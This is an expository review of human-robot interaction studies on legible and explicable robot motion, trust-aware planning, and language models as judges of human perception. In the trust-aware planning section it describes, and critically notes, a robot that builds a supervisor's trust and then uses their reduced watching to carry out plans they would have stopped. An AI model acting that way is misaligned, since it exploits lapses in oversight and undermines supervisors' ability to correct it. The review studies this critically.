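In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each person worked with three motion programs, in a sequence that varied between people. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist and turn. Predictable motion took the most efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated that path using the 2013 formula.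 The researchers compared the programs on the third of four orders, when the two remaining cups stood close together.

People worked out the robot's goal 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion ($p = 0.01$), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. When the cups stood far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well, because a direct reach was clear enough. People were much slower with functional motion than with either. But the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible one, so this result shows a worst case rather than typical performance.

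The effect on the time to finish the whole order is less clear. Some people who guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check, which slowed them down, and the difference in total time was not significant ($p = 0.27$). However, 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The published test appears to treat the 54 measurements as coming from 54 different people, which makes it harder to detect a small difference that most people share. So total time probably fell a little. The robot also took the same time for every movement, so the longer legible path added no time, though it might in practice.

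Twelve people preferred the legible program. It also scored significantly higher than the predictable one when people chose which was fastest, easiest and most to their liking. Its ratings for trust and fluency were slightly but not significantly higher, and people felt equally safe with both.

Surprisingly, people tended to rate the legible reach as closer to what they would have expected, and some called the predictable reach "inefficient". Dragan and colleagues suggest that people rationalised, coming to see whichever motion was easier to work with as the natural one. To check, they asked 16 other people to picture the reach they expected and then choose between two videos. These people chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time ($p = 0.025$). That $p$-value matches 22 of 32 choices, so each person seems to have chosen twice, and treating both choices as independent overstates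 the evidence.

If people do rationalise, ratings collected after a shared task partly measure how well the task went. A robot trained on such ratings would treat helpful behaviour as if it were expected behaviour. Rationalising may not be the whole explanation, though, because people in the 2013 experiment who only watched HERB also found its curved reach no less expected than the straight one.

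### Showing a user what the robot has inferred

In the tea task, the person has to infer the robot's goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* deals with the reverse case, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. The person can't see the guess, so if the arm moves in a direction that would suit both a tissue and a cup, they have to keep steering, even when the robot has guessed correctly and could finish alone.

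The robot updates the probability of each goal from the person's joystick commands and takes the most probable one, $g^{*}$. It then chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w\Big[\log P(a \mid g^{*}) - \log \max_{g \neq g^{*}} P(a \mid g)\Big] - d(a, g^{*})$$

Here $P(a \mid g)$ is the probability that a person heading for $g$ would command $a$, and $d(a, g^{*})$ is the distance left to the inferred goal after the action. The bracketed term is large when the action would make sense for $g^{*}$ but for no other goal. With $w = 0$, the robot takes the direct path. The program blends the chosen action with the person's command, giving the robot more weight as it becomes more certain of the goal and gets closer to it. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over.

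In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The program paused halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly in 54% of trials with $w = 0$, which is close to guessing, in 96% with $w = 5$ and in 99% with $w = 10$. Their ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose with each setting, from 3.9 to 6.7 to 8.35 out of 10. Ratings of the collaboration rose from 4.25 with $w = 0$ to 7.0 with $w = 5$, but no further with $w = 10$, because some people found that setting too assertive.

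Fifteen people then used a real six-jointed arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, their effort fell by 27% ($p = 0.004$) and their average rating of the collaboration rose from 5.28 to 8.17. Average task time rose from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds, and the published test statistic implies that nobody was faster with legible motion.

The effort score is the average strength of the joystick input at each moment. Since the legible reaches also lasted longer, the total input per reach fell by only about 18%. That reduction is still useful to the people with motor impairments whom the system is meant to help, and they may gladly accept a reach that takes a second longer. However, the study doesn't report recruiting any of them.

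The experiments also did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should expose the mistake sooner. But the weight on the person's commands can fall from 60% to 20% as the robot grows more confident, so even a person who sees the mistake at once might have to push harder to correct it.

### Passing in a hallway

Someone walking towards a robot in a hallway can already tell which end it is heading for, but they need to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* compares motion that makes the robot's destination legible with motion that makes its passing side legible. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot drove the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot.

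One version made its destination legible. Another signalled a passing side chosen at random. Two adapted to the walker. "Adaptive side" predicted which side the walker would take and signalled the other, while "social momentum" reinforced whichever way of passing was already emerging from both their movements. The fifth only avoided collisions.

| Version | Rated competence (1–9) | Seconds of warning | Robot's share of the avoidance |
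| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Random side | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Collision avoidance only | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Legible destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

"Seconds of warning" is how long before the closest approach the two were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart.

The researchers had three hypotheses about attentive walkers, and the results partly supported each of them:

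- Legible motion would beat plain collision avoidance. All three versions that signalled a side led to smoother walking, but people rated only the two adaptive ones as more competent. The legible destination brought no benefit.
- Signalling a side would beat signalling a destination. It did for smoothness, but again only the adaptive versions earned better competence ratings.
- Adapting would beat a fixed side. People rated the adaptive versions as more competent, but did not walk significantly more smoothly with them.

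Making the robot's destination legible doesn't help here. The clearest way to show that it is heading to the end of a hallway is to go straight down it, but this doesn't show people which side it will pass them on. This path is also the most predictable, so a robot can be predictable and legible about its goal and still get in people's way.

The results don't fully separate the effect of signalling from the effect of giving way. If a robot moves aside, the predicted gap grows whether or not the person has understood anything, and the versions that gave the most warning also avoided people the most. The best evidence for signalling comes from the version that chose a side at random. It matched the side people usually chose in only 51% of encounters, compared with 76% for plain collision avoidance, but still gave almost a second more warning.

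A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only the two adaptive versions and plain collision avoidance. The fourth hypothesis was that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but distraction had no detectable influence on the effect of legible motion.

The distracted walkers rated all three versions about equally, so ratings alone would not have shown the benefit of social momentum. They walked more smoothly with it than with plain collision avoidance ($p < 0.05$) and had 2.35 seconds of warning instead of 0.81.

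### Earning trust and then using it

The hallway robot meets people briefly, but a robot at work may have the same supervisor for months. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) treat trust as something such a robot can build with explicable plans and use later. A supervisor with little trust in the robot watches it often and stops plans that look wrong. As trust grows, the supervisor spends more time on other work, and the robot can then use its most efficient plan.

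The robot chooses between an explicable plan and its optimal plan at each of four trust levels, using a Markov decision process in which the trust levels are the states. An explicable plan raises trust by one level. An optimal plan that looks wrong also raises trust if nobody watches, because the supervisor learns only that the robot finished the task. If the supervisor does watch, trust is likely to fall. Let $\omega_i$ be the probability that the supervisor watches at trust level $i$. The expected cost of plan $\pi$ is

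$$(1 - \omega_i)\, c_R(\pi) + \omega_i\, c_{\text{watched}}(\pi)$$

where $c_{\text{watched}}$ includes the penalty for an unfinished task if the supervisor stops the robot.

Zahedi and colleagues estimate from their experiment that people watch the robot 72% of the time at the lowest trust level and 23% at the highest. Suppose the explicable plan costs 12, while the optimal plan costs 6 if nobody watches and 30 if the supervisor stops it. At the lowest trust level, the optimal plan has an expected cost of $0.28 \times 6 + 0.72 \times 30 \approx 23.3$, so the explicable plan is better. At the highest, the optimal plan's expected cost falls to about 11.5, which makes it slightly better. The full calculation also includes the effect of each choice on future trust. In most of the settings the researchers tried, the best policy was to be explicable at the two lower trust levels and optimal at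 the two higher ones.

Seventy-nine people, nearly all of them students, supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. Their map differed from the robot's, so the robot's optimal route looked wrong to them. In each round they could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but they lost points if the robot failed. The researchers assigned each person a robot that was trust-aware, always explicable, always optimal or random.

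On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one ($p = 0.032$) and 0.39 for the always optimal one ($p < 0.001$). The trust-aware robot's total cost, including the time people spent watching, averaged 156, compared with 3,170 for the always explicable robot.

That twentyfold saving comes mainly from one task:

| Task | Cost of explicable plan | Cost of optimal plan |
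| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | 500 | 19 |

The robot did task 4 when trust was at its highest. The always explicable robot's plan for that task had a cost of 500 each time, or 3,000 over six rounds, while the trust-aware robot's plan had a cost of 19. The saving would be far smaller in work that resembled the first three tasks.

The researchers also found no significant difference in how fast trust grew with the trust-aware and always explicable robots, and conclude that the two seem to differ little. This is weak evidence, because they excluded everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. Judging by their published statistics, this left only 18 people with the trust-aware robot and 10 with the always explicable one. The measured growth was larger for the always explicable robot. The exclusions could also bias the comparison, since how often people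 watch depends partly on how the robot behaves.

In this method, a supervisor who trusts the robot watches it less but doesn't understand it any better. Their map stays wrong, and the robot uses their trust to do things they would have stopped if they had seen them. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's own model is correct, in which case this does no harm. They suggest that a designer who doubts the model add a large penalty for unobserved failures, so that the robot doesn't encourage complete trust. The robot could also correct the supervisor's map. The theory allows this, because a plan with a sufficient explanation counts as explicable, but the experiment compared only routes.

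### Can a language model judge on people's behalf?

All these studies needed people to watch, rate or work with a robot. A robot could test many more plans if a language model could predict whether an observer would find each one explicable. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with models from late 2023. They wrote 20 situations in which a robot's behaviour might be explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately ambiguous, and put the same questions to the models and to 100 people. GPT-4's answers closely matched people's.

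The researchers then added a sentence stating that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations. Of 20 people who watched a video with the robot blurred out, 15 answered correctly. A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it could not see the robot but still answered incorrectly.

Verma and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same questions ten times each and found that its answers changed. This is weaker evidence, because their main result uses the highest randomness setting. The good results on the original questions also call for some caution. The prompt for one explicability question included the route the observer expected and mentioned obstacles the observer didn't know about, so the model only had to compare a plan with a stated expectation. A deployed robot would first have to work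 out what $M_H$ contains.

Later models do better on general tests of reasoning about other people's minds. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that the stronger commercial models score at or sometimes above the human average on standardised tests, but leaves open whether the ability generalises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs, in ToMATO, a 2025 test built from conversations between models that had different information. A judge of explicability would have to understand false beliefs.

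Tests that involve robots give mixed results. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a robot and had them estimate how each person had felt. The models' estimates of enjoyment matched people's own ratings fairly well, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.72. The models also estimated how strange the conversation had felt, which was the question closest to inexplicability. For all five models, these estimates correlated negatively with people's own ratings, from −0.44 to −0.67.

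Lockwood and colleagues conclude that the models mistook engagement for comfort. A scoring error could produce the same pattern, because the researchers had to reverse the strangeness scale to get a comfort scale. In their test with invented conversations, the strangeness scores fell as the conversations became friendlier. They count this as a failure, but it would be the sensible answer if a high score meant "strange". A live trial supports their conclusion more directly, though it had only four participants. On average, the participants rated the strangeness of talking to a robot that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3.5 out of 5, while the model estimated 1.25.

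It may be easier for a model to judge from outside the conversation. Lockwood and colleagues cite work by Wachowiak and colleagues in which models, acting as observers, judged scenarios with robots, and their judgments correlated with people's at 0.82 to 0.83. However, those models were too positive and understood video poorly. If a model needs a written description of the robot's movement instead, someone has to decide which details an observer would notice. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) tests models on the scenes themselves and includes several people's answers about each scene.

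*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues against replacing human participants with language models, partly because different models can give substantially different answers. If a robot's designer switched to another model, the robot might start to classify different plans as explicable, even though the people around it had not changed.

A more modest use is to predict people's ratings from a sample of them. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) does this without a language model. It uses a network of causes and effects to predict how competent a moving robot seems and how clear its intention is, then searches for behaviour that would seem better. It reports an 83% improvement in perceived competence for navigation that had seemed incompetent. Methods that learn from data often need many labelled examples,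 so *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a handful of examples and has it predict further ratings.

This approach still needs people, but fewer of them, and it could suit explicability better than giving the model no examples. If the examples come from people who think that a robot slips on ice, their answers contain evidence of that belief that the model would otherwise lack. However, the examples would have to be comparisons of which behaviour people expect more, not ratings of performance.
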